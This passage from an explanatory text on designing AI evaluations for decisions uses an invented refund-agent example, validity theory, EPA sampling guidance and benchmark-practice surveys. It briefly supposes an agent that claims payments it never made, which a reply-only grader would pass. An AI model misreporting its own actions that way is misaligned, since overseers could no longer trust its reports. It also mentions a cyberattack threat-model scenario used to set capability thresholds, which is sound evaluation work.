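# Designing an AI evaluation for a decision: its parts, their hidden assumptions, and how a score misleads

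## What an evaluation consists of, and why a score alone decides nothing

An evaluation of an AI system gives the system tasks, grades what it does and reports the result to someone who has a use for it. Developers evaluate a model before they release it, and companies evaluate one before they use it for a job. Governments have begun to write evaluations into law. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act involve benchmarks, which are standardized evaluations for comparing systems.

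Benchmarks began as an aid to funding decisions. DARPA, the American defense research agency, had funded much of the early work on AI but seen little of what researchers promised. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, under which researchers worked on narrow problems with public data and had to show results on data they had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) uses this history to argue that people now use benchmark scores to justify claims the benchmarks were not designed to support.

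### One refund request, from task to decision

In an invented example, a company that sells household goods online has built an AI agent to handle refund requests. The head of customer service must choose whether an employee approves every refund before it is paid or the agent settles requests alone. This is the *decision*, a choice between stated actions made by a named person or body. It depends only on how often the agent would get live requests wrong if nobody checked. That frequency is the *target quantity*, and nobody can measure it before the agent is at work, so the company builds a test.

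The *task* is the kind of work the agent gets, along with the tools, instructions and conditions it works under. Here the agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, pays or declines, and replies. An *item* is one concrete test case of the task. In one item a customer writes that a $48 kettle arrived cracked twelve days ago and asks for the money back. The same order contains $20 worth of mugs, which arrived whole, and the policy allows thirty days for damaged goods, so the right settlement is a single payment of $48. (Usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, calls the single test case a task, while Carro and colleagues keep that word for the specification of the problem.)

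A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at one item. The same agent can pay $48 in one trial and $68 in the next, because a language model's output varies between runs, so evaluators often run several trials per item. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its harness, the software that processes its inputs, manages its tool calls and returns results. Truong and Koyejo (2025) also treat the combination as the test subject in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook. If the company changes the harness after the test, the agent it now has is different from the one that was scored.

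A *grader*, which may be a program, another model or a person, judges the trial. It can look at the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, or at the outcome, which is the state the agent left behind. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. In the kettle item, a grader that reads only the agent's reply will pass a trial in which the agent promised $48 and paid nothing.

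The guide also sketches a set of graders for a refund agent. One checks that the records show the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the payment to $100 or less and sent a confirmation. A language model with a written rubric judges whether the reply showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The designer must decide whether a trial passes only by satisfying every grader or by reaching a weighted total. Under a weighted total, points for a courteous reply can partly offset those lost for a wrong payment.

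*Aggregation* is the rule that turns many graded trials into one number, the *score*. Different rules can give very different scores for the same trials. If an agent succeeds in 75 percent of its trials, the chance that three trials all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, while the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. The invented company uses the share of trials passed. It runs 400 items once each and 390 pass, so the score is 97.5 percent.

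The *cut-off* is the score at which the decision maker acts differently. The *decision rule* is the statement, written before the results come in, of which action follows each result: at 97 percent or more the agent works alone, and below that an employee approves each refund. The *required level* is a value of the target quantity, here the true error rate at which the better choice changes, given what reviews and wrong refunds cost. It need not correspond to the cut-off. A *false pass* means letting the agent work alone although its true error rate is higher than the required level, and a *false fail* means continuing to review an agent that was good enough.

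Under the rule, a score of 97.5 percent means no review. But the score is calculated from 390 passes on prepared cases, and that calculation alone doesn't show how the agent will handle real customers' money.

### What the instrument measures

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark is a measuring instrument, like a psychological test. In an intelligence test, people solve items, the tester computes a score, and an employer cares about the score because it may indicate something about the person. In an AI evaluation, the system takes the test, and people likewise want the score for what it may indicate about the system.

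Sometimes that something else is a *construct*, an ability or tendency that nobody can observe directly and that evaluators infer from performance. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for AI evaluation, contrasts accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, which an evaluator can measure directly, with mathematical reasoning, which requires a working definition and indirect evidence such as varied problem sets and expert assessments. The refund company could measure its target quantity directly by counting the agent's wrong refunds once it is at work. Had the company relied on a public "reasoning" benchmark, it would have had to argue that the score reflects reasoning ability and that this ability predicts how well the agent handles refunds.

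*Reliability* is how closely a score would repeat if someone took the measurement again. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, a guide from the American testing organization ETS, describes it as consistency across occasions, editions of a test and the raters who score it. If the company reran its 400 items with the same agent and got 91 percent, the original 97.5 percent would be a poor basis for a decision.

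*Validity* is how well evidence and argument support a particular use of a score. A score can be reliable without being valid. A grader that reads only the agent's replies might give it 97.5 percent every week for a year, but the score would be useless for the decision about review if the agent often reports payments it has not made.

### Measurement plus assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka, whose paper the journal *Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2026, put the logic of the matter in one line:

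$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

*M(F)* stands for the measurements on a set of models *F*, *A* for additional assumptions, and *I* for the inference someone wants to draw. The measurements imply the inference only when combined with the assumptions. If one of the assumptions turns out to be false, the score doesn't change and the conclusion may still be true, but the evaluation no longer gives a reason to believe it.

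They wrote this for predictive benchmarks, in which a model predicts the labels in a fixed dataset, so it needs some adapting for an agent that moves money. They break a long inference into short ones and give each its own conditions.

*Generalization* goes from the items in the test to further items from the same source. The measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

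where *f* is the model, *Dₑ* the evaluation data and *ℓ* the error on a single item. For the refund agent *ℓ* is 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail, which gives 10/400, or 2.5 percent. The quantity of interest is the expected error, *R(f)* = E[*ℓ(f(X), Y)*], the average over the whole population from which the items came. Three conditions suffice to get from the measured error to the expected one: the data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The company breaks the first if its engineers spend a month adjusting the agent's instructions until these particular 400 items pass. It breaks the second if someone picked the requests that looked clearest. Weaker versions of the conditions can sometimes do, though Freiesleben and Zezulka warn that the margin of error may then grow substantially.

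If the conditions hold, the company knows roughly how the agent performs on requests like those in its file, which might be last spring's emails. *Extrapolation* means applying this result to other versions of the work, such as requests by chat or in the weeks after Christmas. It requires performance to be robust across related problems and data, and scores on one metric to be informative about scores on other relevant metrics. These requirements mostly have to be checked by testing. In image classification, researchers found that rankings of models held up on new data while absolute accuracy dropped. Stable rankings are little help to a company judging one agent against a fixed cut-off.

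*Conceptualization* is the inference from performance on benchmarks to performance on the task as people understand it, here "settling refund requests correctly." It depends more on conceptual argument than on data. The test problem has to capture the essentials of the task, the items have to represent the kinds of case it includes, and the metric has to reflect what doing the task well means. ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, fell short on the metric because it counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five guesses. For a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer," the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan score perfectly. Two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign count as an error, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

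Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators who confuse a metric with the criterion it stands for risk losing the ability to ask whether the metric is appropriate. For example, "the database shows a $48 refund" is a metric for the criterion that the customer gets what the policy promises. If the customer's card has expired, the database may show the refund even though the money never reached their bank account.

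*Decision* goes from performance on the task to an action. Its conditions come from the educational-testing theorist Michael Kane. The decision rule must reflect the value of the possible results, treat the relevant groups fairly, and have no undesirable systemic effects compared with other rules. For refunds, the cut-off must reflect the costs of errors and reviews. The agent must not turn down valid requests more often when the customer writes poor English. The company should also ask what happens once customers learn which phrases produce a payment. A company can therefore interpret its score correctly and still lack grounds for acting on it. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that rejecting a use of a score does not necessarily undermine its interpretation.

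They also discuss a further inference, *predictability*, which has nothing to do with deployment. It concludes from many models' poor scores that there is a limit to how well the subject itself can be predicted. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes in the lives of American 15-year-olds. The best score on any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. These scores raise the question of whether such lives are inherently unpredictable, but a company choosing how to handle refunds doesn't need to answer that kind of question about the world.

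Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing an image from Kane, compare the steps to the spans of a bridge. The inference can fail at one step even if the others are sound, so effort is best spent on the weakest step. Adding 4,000 more emails from last spring would strengthen the company's generalization, but it wouldn't show how the system will perform at Christmas.

The procedure they recommend is standard in human testing, where three American professional bodies, AERA, APA and NCME, jointly publish guidance called *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The evaluator states the intended inference, lists its conditions, gathers evidence for and against each, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, if the refund company has good evidence for simple claims under $100 and thin evidence for everything else, it can let the agent settle those simple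 claims alone and keep an employee on the rest.

### Whether validity belongs to the test or to its use

The chain of inferences rests on Kane's view, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, that people validate an interpretation or use of scores. They set out the claims as an argument, with its inferences and supporting assumptions, and judge whether it is coherent, complete and plausible. On this view, it makes no sense to call the 400 refund items valid in themselves. They might support a decision about email refunds at this company but none at a competitor with a different policy.

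Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, treat validity as a property of the test. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results, whether or not anyone has evidence of this. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, separate three questions that they think validity theorists have combined: whether the test measures what its makers intend, whether there is enough evidence to think so, and whether people ought to use it. They write that calling a thermometer valid for measuring temperature is a different kind of statement from saying that employers may justifiably hire people by IQ score. A bad use remains bad even if the test measures well, and good intentions cannot make up for bad measurement. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score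 use*, also wants to separate support for what a score means from support for what people do with it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka nevertheless regard the accounts of Kane and Borsboom as complementary, because Borsboom's describes what must be true for a test to measure something, while Kane's describes how anyone could come to know that it does. They follow Hood (2009), whose *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* made the same case for combining Borsboom's account with that of Samuel Messick, an earlier theorist who placed validity in the inferences people draw. Truong and Koyejo already apply this combination to AI in the June 2026 edition of *AI Measurement Science*. They adopt existence and causation as the standard for validity and, because response data alone cannot show that a test meets it, have evaluators build up several kinds of evidence.

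This reconciliation seems right for truth and evidence, but it does not resolve Borsboom and Wijsen's complaint about use. A better reply is the chain itself, in which the decision step has its own conditions and a precise score cannot offset an unfair rule. The dispute would matter a great deal for an evaluation that claimed to measure honesty, but it matters less for the refund agent, because an error rate is a count and involves no hidden attribute.

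Kane's approach helps someone who has to act on a score because it puts the conditions in writing, where a colleague can object to them. Suppose all 400 refund items came from tickets that staff had managed to close. Then no item includes a customer who never found the order number and gave up. Letting the agent work alone is sensible only if such customers are rare or unimportant, but nobody at the company decided that they were. This is a silent assumption, meaning a condition that the decision depends on but that nobody has written down or checked.

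## Writing down the decision before building the test

The remedy for unstated assumptions, like the one about customers who gave up, is to write a page before collecting any test items. The page lists who will decide and when, what actions they can take, how much harm each kind of error would do, and what other evidence will count.

The refund company and all its figures are invented, but they show what each entry is for. The page names the head of customer service as the decision maker because someone has to put a monetary value on an angry customer, and the engineers who build the test don't have the authority to do that.

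Besides reviewing every claim or none, the company might let the agent settle only claims under $100 on its own. The test would then need enough of these small claims to measure the agent's error rate on them separately, which is easy to arrange before the test is built and often impossible afterwards. If the company's lawyers will forbid unsupervised payments whatever the score, the test can't affect the decision and there is no reason to build it.

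Then come the costs. Compared with review, a correct settlement by the agent saves $4 of an employee's time. A wrong one leaves the company $76 worse off, which is $80 of damage less the $4 saved. If *e* is the agent's error rate, the average gain per request is

$$4(1-e) - 76e = 4 - 80e$$

This is zero when *e* is 0.05, so the required level is 95 percent correct. (The cut-off of 97 percent is a separate choice.) The formula assumes that the reviewing employee never makes a mistake, and it assigns the same cost to a $20 overpayment as to a wrong refusal on a $900 sofa. Both simplifications should be written down so that the head of customer service can reject them.

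The cost of misjudging the agent depends on what the agent's own mistakes cost. If the company lets an agent with a 10 percent error rate work alone, it loses $4 on every request. If it turns away an agent with a 2 percent error rate, it forgoes $2.40 on every request. A false pass therefore costs more than a false fail here, but less than twice as much.

The decision is due at the end of September, when the company hires extra staff for Christmas, so a better test that isn't finished until November would come too late. The other evidence might include a security review and two weeks in which the agent drafts settlements and an employee checks them. The company should decide in advance how each could affect the decision. If a bad security review would rule out the agent whatever its test score, it makes sense to do the review first. If the company will also use the two weeks of drafts as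 evidence, the test can concentrate on rare requests, because the drafts will cover the common ones.

### Four kinds of decision

The refund company has to approve or refuse one system, so it needs an absolute measure of the agent's error rate on live requests to compare with 5 percent. If the test items are easier than real requests, the score will be too high, and comparing it with a fixed threshold won't correct for that.

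Suppose the company had already decided to automate and was choosing between two agents. It would need to know the difference between their error rates on the same work. Each percentage point of difference is worth 80 cents a request, so the company could weigh accuracy against price. Items that are a little too easy for both agents may do little harm, much as the rankings of image classifiers held up on new data while their accuracy fell. But a test on which both agents score 99 percent would be of little use. Such a test is "saturated", a term used in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

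The supplier may update the underlying model after approval, and the company must then decide whether to bring back review. For this decision, it needs to measure how much the error rate has changed since the last test. The company has to keep the items, instructions and grader the same, because a stricter grader would raise the measured error rate just as a worse agent would. It also has to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Reusing the same items can show that the agent has got worse at last year's requests, but not that customers have started sending new ones.

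To rule out a danger, an evaluator needs to know the most a system can do when a skilled person is trying to make it cause harm, and its usual behavior is a poor guide to that. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an evaluator measuring the upper limit of a capability may need to adjust the prompts from run to run so that the model refuses less often or understands the task better. In the refund test, the same adjustments would produce a score for an agent that customers won't deal with, unless the company also deploys the adjusted instructions.

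### A precedent from pollution control

The most fully developed version of this kind of planning is the Data Quality Objectives process, seven steps that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends following before sampling soil, water or waste. EPA's *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2006) applies them to an incinerator in the Midwest. The plant collects fly ash while cleaning its exhaust gases and has been sending it to a municipal landfill. It has begun to burn waste that may include electrical appliances and batteries, so the ash may now contain hazardous amounts of cadmium. Sending the ash to a landfill approved for hazardous waste would cost far more. The table compares the plant's answers with those of the invented refund company.

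| Step | Incinerator ash | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the problem | The ash may contain too much cadmium. The plant manager leads the team and wants to spend less than $2,500 on sampling. | Reviewing every refund is expensive. The head of customer service must decide by the end of September. |
| 2. Identify the goal of the study | Determine whether a container must go to the hazardous-waste landfill or can go to the municipal one. | Determine whether the agent can settle requests alone or needs an employee's approval. |
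| 3. Identify information inputs | Cadmium that leaches out in a standard extraction procedure. Federal rules supply the limit. | Graded settlements of test requests. The costs of errors and reviews supply the required level. |
| 4. Define the boundaries of the study | All the ash in one full container. | All requests over the coming year, including those at Christmas and those from customers who give up. |
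| 5. Develop the analytic approach | If the mean concentration is 1.0 mg/L or more, use the hazardous-waste landfill; otherwise use the municipal one. | If the true error rate is below 5 percent, the agent works alone; otherwise an employee approves each refund. |
| 6. Specify performance or acceptance criteria | Limits on the chance of each kind of wrong disposal. | Limits on the chance of a false pass and of a false fail. |
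| 7. Develop the plan for obtaining data | The cheapest sampling plan that meets those limits. | The cheapest set of items, trials and graders that meets those limits. |

In the fifth step, the team writes its rule as if it knew the truth. Although it never will, this makes people settle what they want to know before they argue about samples. They also have to choose which summary of the truth matters. EPA suggests a mean for chemicals that could cause cancer after long exposure, and a percentile where only a small part of the population may exceed the limit, as with some chemicals that cause acute harm. The refund company's 5 percent is a mean. If one settlement in a thousand could cost the company $50,000, the mean error rate would be the wrong summary to use.

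The fourth step depended on a pilot study. The plant found that the ash was fairly uniform within a container but varied a good deal between containers, so it makes a separate decision for each one. The refund company might find that the agent handles damaged goods reliably and late returns badly, and make two decisions instead of one. More decisions mean more chances to be wrong. If the chance of error is 1 percent for each container and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a hundred containers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

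For the sixth step, EPA recommends starting with at most a 1 percent chance of each kind of error, except in a band near the limit where mistakes matter little, and writing down the reasons for allowing more. It has no policy favoring a particular figure, and it cautions teams against arbitrary ones. Teams are supposed to go back and forth between the sixth and seventh steps until they have balanced the cost of sampling against the risk of error.

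*Steps in the Data Quality Objectives Process*, a summary from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, puts cost in the seventh and last step, which is to choose the most resource-effective design that satisfies all the objectives. A company that begins with whatever tickets are easy to export is saving effort before it has set the objectives its design must satisfy.

The precedent applies only partly to AI evaluation. The ash doesn't change while it waits in its container, but a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. A laboratory can also measure cadmium well below its regulatory limit, while "reasoning" has no such limit and no agreed unit. The process applies best to decisions like the refund one, where the target quantity is a count.

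### Starting from a threat

An evaluator who has to rule out a danger can rarely look up the required level. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) propose four steps for setting it: defining the decision process, describing the threats and the concrete scenarios in which they would do harm, working out which capabilities would make a critical difference in those scenarios, and setting a threshold for each capability.

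In their example, a decision maker must choose whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. At the first step, they assume that experts will interpret the results and that the decision maker cares only about the next year and one jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluation doesn't need a nuclear scenario. At the second step, they narrow the threat to insiders, meaning developers who already work at the facilities.

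This choice removes much of what a general test of hacking ability would contain. Insiders can already program and know the systems, so help with either makes little difference to them, and they don't need to research the target from outside. They lack the ability to move between machines on the network without being stopped. Gekker and colleagues make that the critical capability and suggest a threshold of 10 percent of attempts succeeding and causing damage.

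If evaluators don't write down the decision first, they may include tasks that are irrelevant to it. Several evaluations of hacking ability borrowed challenges from CSAW, a long-running security competition. Some of those challenges have little to do with security, and one amounts to finding a path through a maze. A model that solves the maze could score higher without being any more dangerous.

The 10 percent threshold is less convincing than the steps that lead to it. Gekker and colleagues offer it as a working assumption, and they acknowledge elsewhere that whether a given success rate is dangerous depends on the threat. An attacker who can try twenty times unnoticed, with an independent 10 percent chance each time, has about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while one whose first failure sets off an alarm has only a 10 percent chance. The scenario should therefore include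 the number of tries, along with the damage from an attack and the benefit lost by withholding a useful system. Gekker and colleagues insist that people agree on the threshold during design, and they ask that it be measurable, tied to the threat and easy to resolve. That way, people at least argue about the threshold before they know which side a given number will favor.

### What the 2026 guidance asks for

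Official guidance has moved in the same direction. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. In its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invites comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists as well as from people who run tests. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft calls for evaluation objectives that specify the intended use of the measurements and the capability to be measured. Evaluators should also document whether each benchmark measures that capability directly or is only a proxy for it.

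"Intended use" can be a vague entry, but whether an agent is good enough can depend on it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but inadequate for working alone. By the refund company's figures, an agent with that accuracy loses $4 a request when it works alone, but it might still save time by drafting settlements for an employee to approve.

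The researchers at Princeton University also point out that, of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and the other on different tasks each time. The refund company could send the first agent's difficult cases to an employee, but it wouldn't know which of the second agent's cases to send. Running every item once would not reveal this difference, so the company has to list the option of splitting the work between the agent and an employee before it designs the test.

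Their experiments also show why it helps to write down how serious each kind of error would be. They tested 14 models, none released after late 2025, and used a language model to check the transcripts for broken rules. On a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Later models may do better, but a company that gave a wrong refund the same weight as a clumsy apology would be overlooking the failure that mattered most to it.

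The International Network advises evaluators to first determine why they are doing the evaluation, then define what they want to measure, and then consider whether the evaluation measures it. In its hiring software example, a business should favor recall (the share of good candidates that the software finds) if it fears missing strong candidates, and precision (the share of the software's picks that are good) if it fears interviewing weak ones. Here the Network comes close to asking how serious each error would be, though its guide excludes the interpretation of results. The guide also refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, which the refund company needs the most help with.

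A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), introduces a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes starting from objectives because an organization can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. The page about the decision could also become just another form to complete. One way to prevent this is to ask whether any possible result of the test would change what the decision maker does.

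### What a test is worth

Personnel psychologists used calculations to address that question in the 1950s. In *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser judged tests by the decisions they improve. They held that a test's value depends on the type of decision, the strategy for using the scores, how people value the outcome, and the cost of testing. *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection* (Roach, 1984), a review for the US Air Force, summarizes their position.

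The usual measure of a selection test was its validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and later performance. Curtis (1967), in *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation*, uses tables that Taylor and Russell published in 1939 to show that a test's usefulness also depends on the share of applicants hired. Suppose half of all applicants would do a job satisfactorily and a test correlates 0.50 with performance. If an employer takes only the top 5 percent of scorers, 88 percent of those hired will be satisfactory. If it has to take 95 percent of applicants, the figure is 52 percent, hardly better than the 50 percent expected from hiring at random.

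Curtis then weighted correct and incorrect decisions by their worth to the US Navy, for tests that selected students for its technical schools. The tests were worth much more by this method than the correlations had indicated. However, the weights are open to doubt because Curtis derived them by assuming that the Navy's existing cut-offs were optimal, so the method could hardly show that a cut-off was wrong.

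According to Roach, Cronbach and Gleser themselves regarded estimating costs as the "Achilles' Heel" of the approach. Roach also quotes a 1967 judgment that the book had made little difference to how employers hired. The refund company can estimate its costs more easily than most employers, since refunds come in dollars and employees have hourly wages, but it still has to guess at the cost of lost customers.

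With those costs the company can work out what an evaluation is worth before it builds one. Suppose the head of customer service, going by the supplier's record, thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the agent errs on 2 percent of requests and a 0.4 probability that it errs on 10 percent. The good agent would gain $2.40 a request and the bad one would lose $4. Letting the agent work alone without a test therefore gives, on average,

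$$0.6 \times 2.40 - 0.4 \times 4.00 = -0.16$$

That is a loss of 16 cents a request, so without a test the company should keep its reviews, which gains it nothing. If it knew for certain which agent it had, it would let only the good one work alone and gain an average of 0.6 × $2.40, or $1.44, a request, which is the most any evaluation could be worth.

A real test makes mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that it passes the good agent and *b* the chance that it passes the bad one. If the company follows the result, its average gain is

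$$V = 0.6 \times a \times 2.40 - 0.4 \times b \times 4.00$$

A test that passes the good agent 90 percent of the time and the bad one 10 percent of the time is worth $1.296 − $0.160, or $1.136 a request. Over 10,000 requests that is $11,360, the most the company should pay to build and run the test. A perfect test would be worth only $3,040 more.

A test made mostly of simple requests might pass the good agent 95 percent of the time and the bad one 90 percent. The formula then gives 1.368 − 1.440, a loss of about 7 cents a request. The company would do better to ignore the result and keep its reviews, so the test is worth nothing. It passes the good agent more often than the useful test does, but it passes the bad one almost as often. A pass therefore raises the probability that the agent is good only from 60 percent to about 61, and letting the agent work alone pays only if that probability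 exceeds 62.5 percent.

The value of a test also depends on what the decision maker believed beforehand. Someone who was already 95 percent sure that the agent was good would let it work alone even after it failed the better test, because the probability that it was good would still be about 68 percent. The better test is therefore worth nothing to that person either. The company should check whether this is the case before spending money on test items.

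Real agents do not fall into just two kinds, and the 0.6 is a judgment, so a colleague might choose 0.5. But rough figures are enough to identify a test that could not change anyone's mind.

### Benchmarks for decisions nobody has foreseen

All this assumes that the people who build a test know which decision it will inform, but the makers of a public benchmark usually don't. A buyer, a regulator and a research funder may all use the same scores, though they can take different actions and face different consequences if they are wrong. A benchmark that exactly fitted the refund company's decision would be of little use to anyone else, and much of a public benchmark's value comes from many people using it.

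The objection is right that such makers cannot write down a single decision or a single required level. EPA ran into the same difficulty. Its *Guidance for the Data Quality Objectives Process* (2000) was for choosing between two conditions, and the 2006 edition added studies that only estimate something, which still need careful planning. In one example, a city wants daily estimates of the bacteria at a river beach. The planners specify an average for the whole public beach, from seven in the morning to seven in the evening, during the swimming season. They don't have to foresee every use of the figure, but an official who wants to close only the upstream half of the beach can see from the specification that the figure won't help.

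Benchmark makers can do the same by stating which uses their scores support. They might write that a score supports comparing models on short refund disputes in English, but not letting any of them pay customers unsupervised. Users then have to establish how the score relates to their own decision. The International Network asks evaluators who borrow a public benchmark to document whether it directly measures what they care about, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts the outcome that interests them.

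Such a statement cannot cover a use nobody has thought of, so makers should also publish results item by item, which NIST's draft suggests they consider. The refund company could pick out the items that resemble its own requests and count the wrong payments at $76 each. It would still need its own evidence about the customers who give up.

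## Choosing tasks that stand for the work the decision is about

The refund company has named its target quantity, the agent's error rate on live requests, but an engineer needs more than that to build a test. Someone has to define what counts as an error, choose the test tasks, and give reasons to think that the agent's errors on those tasks predict its errors with customers.

### From a vague idea to a pass or a fail

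Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a four-level scheme from political scientists, who have long measured things like democracy and ideology. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a term, and the *systematized concept* is one explicit version of it. The *instrument* is the procedure that produces measurements, such as a classifier or a set of scoring rules. The *measurements* are the instrument's results on individual cases.

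Suppose a developer wants to know how often its system writes demeaning text. One definition includes text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations," but two people could disagree about whether a sentence fits it. Wallach and colleagues therefore narrow it to patterns such as equating a social group with an animal, an object or a disease. The developer can then train a classifier to label each output for those patterns.

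The company has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure an error rate. Suppose 2 percent of requests come from customers who missed the thirty-day limit by a day. The written policy is to decline them, but employees have always paid. The agent declines them all, and it gets another 4 percent of requests wrong for other reasons. Its error rate is 4 percent under the written policy, and the company gains 80 cents a request by the formula 4 − 80*e*. If employees' practice is the standard, the error rate is 6 percent and the company loses 80 cents a request. More testing won't resolve this, and the head of customer service has to decide whether turning those customers away is a mistake.

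Wallach and colleagues criticize AI researchers for tending to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers who had only a broad definition, so the workers had to use their own ideas of a stereotype, which may have contradicted one another. Writing down the systematized concept also lets more people take part, such as a customer-service manager who can't read the grader's code but can object to a sentence about late claims.

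### Outcomes and abilities

The further the company's claim is from what the evaluator measured, the more evidence the company needs. *Measurement to Meaning* gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and considers two conclusions someone might draw. One is that the system will also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook accurately, which is a claim about an observable outcome, or what the framework calls a *criterion*. The other is that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, which is a claim about a construct.

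The framework treats the textbook claim as reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. That reason is doubtful, since the Olympiad is for school pupils and its problems don't require university mathematics. An evaluator could easily test the claim by giving the system fifty questions from the textbook and counting the right answers.

The claim about expert reasoning would need more support than any such count. The evaluator would have to say what expert reasoning includes and show that the problems cover it. They would also have to rule out other explanations for the score, such as memory of similar problems, and check that the score rises and falls with other measures of reasoning. Someone who defines reasoning differently could accept all that evidence and still reject the conclusion.

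A decision maker should therefore prefer a claim about an outcome whenever the decision allows it, as the refund decision does. A company that wants to give every employee a general assistant can't list the work in advance, so it may have to rely on a claim about ability. *Measurement to Meaning* also warns against discarding a test just because it doesn't support a broader claim. Olympiad scores may be poor evidence of human-level reasoning but still good evidence of how well a model solves competition problems.

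### What benchmark makers do in practice

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how published benchmarks for language models handle these steps. They started with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, a small language model, left 522. Then 29 experts checked these by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

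One expert answered questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made for it. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses only artificially constructed tasks | 28.5% |
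| Takes items only from datasets that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Takes some of its items that way | a further 27.0% |
| Draws at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test when comparing results | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence that it measures what it is supposed to | 53.4% |

The reviewers classed 47.8 percent of the definitions that the papers gave as contested, so about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault. Some concepts, such as harmlessness, have no agreed meaning, and a benchmark maker can only choose a definition and state it. Leaving out the uncertainty in the scores is harder to excuse, because a buyer who reads that one model scored 81 and another 79 can't tell whether the difference would persist in a second run.

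These percentages are approximate. When two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences and everything since 2024.

### Does the task resemble the work?

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence about work that involves the awkward numbers the test leaves out.

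The refund test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose every item is one complete message, with the order number and a clear account of the damage. In reality 30 percent of customers leave something out, and the agent has to ask a question and make sense of the reply. If it errs on 2 percent of the complete requests and 15 percent of the others, its live error rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.059$$

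The test would give a score of about 98 percent, above the cut-off of 97. The company would remove review and lose 72 cents a request, a false pass. Adding more items of the same kind would only make the 98 percent more precise. The company has to change the task so that a simulated customer can answer questions. (Which requests to include, and how many, is a matter of sampling.)

A task can also demand something that the work doesn't. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 percent of benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. An agent that pays the right customer the right amount but misplaces a bracket in its report would fail such an item. If the live system doesn't need the report, that failure pushes the evaluation toward a false fail. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting separately and allowing retries. GSM8K,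 a set of school-level word problems, presented a similar difficulty. Its creators wanted to measure reasoning, so they gave their model a calculator to keep arithmetic slips from obscuring it.

### Are the tools, instructions and effort the same?

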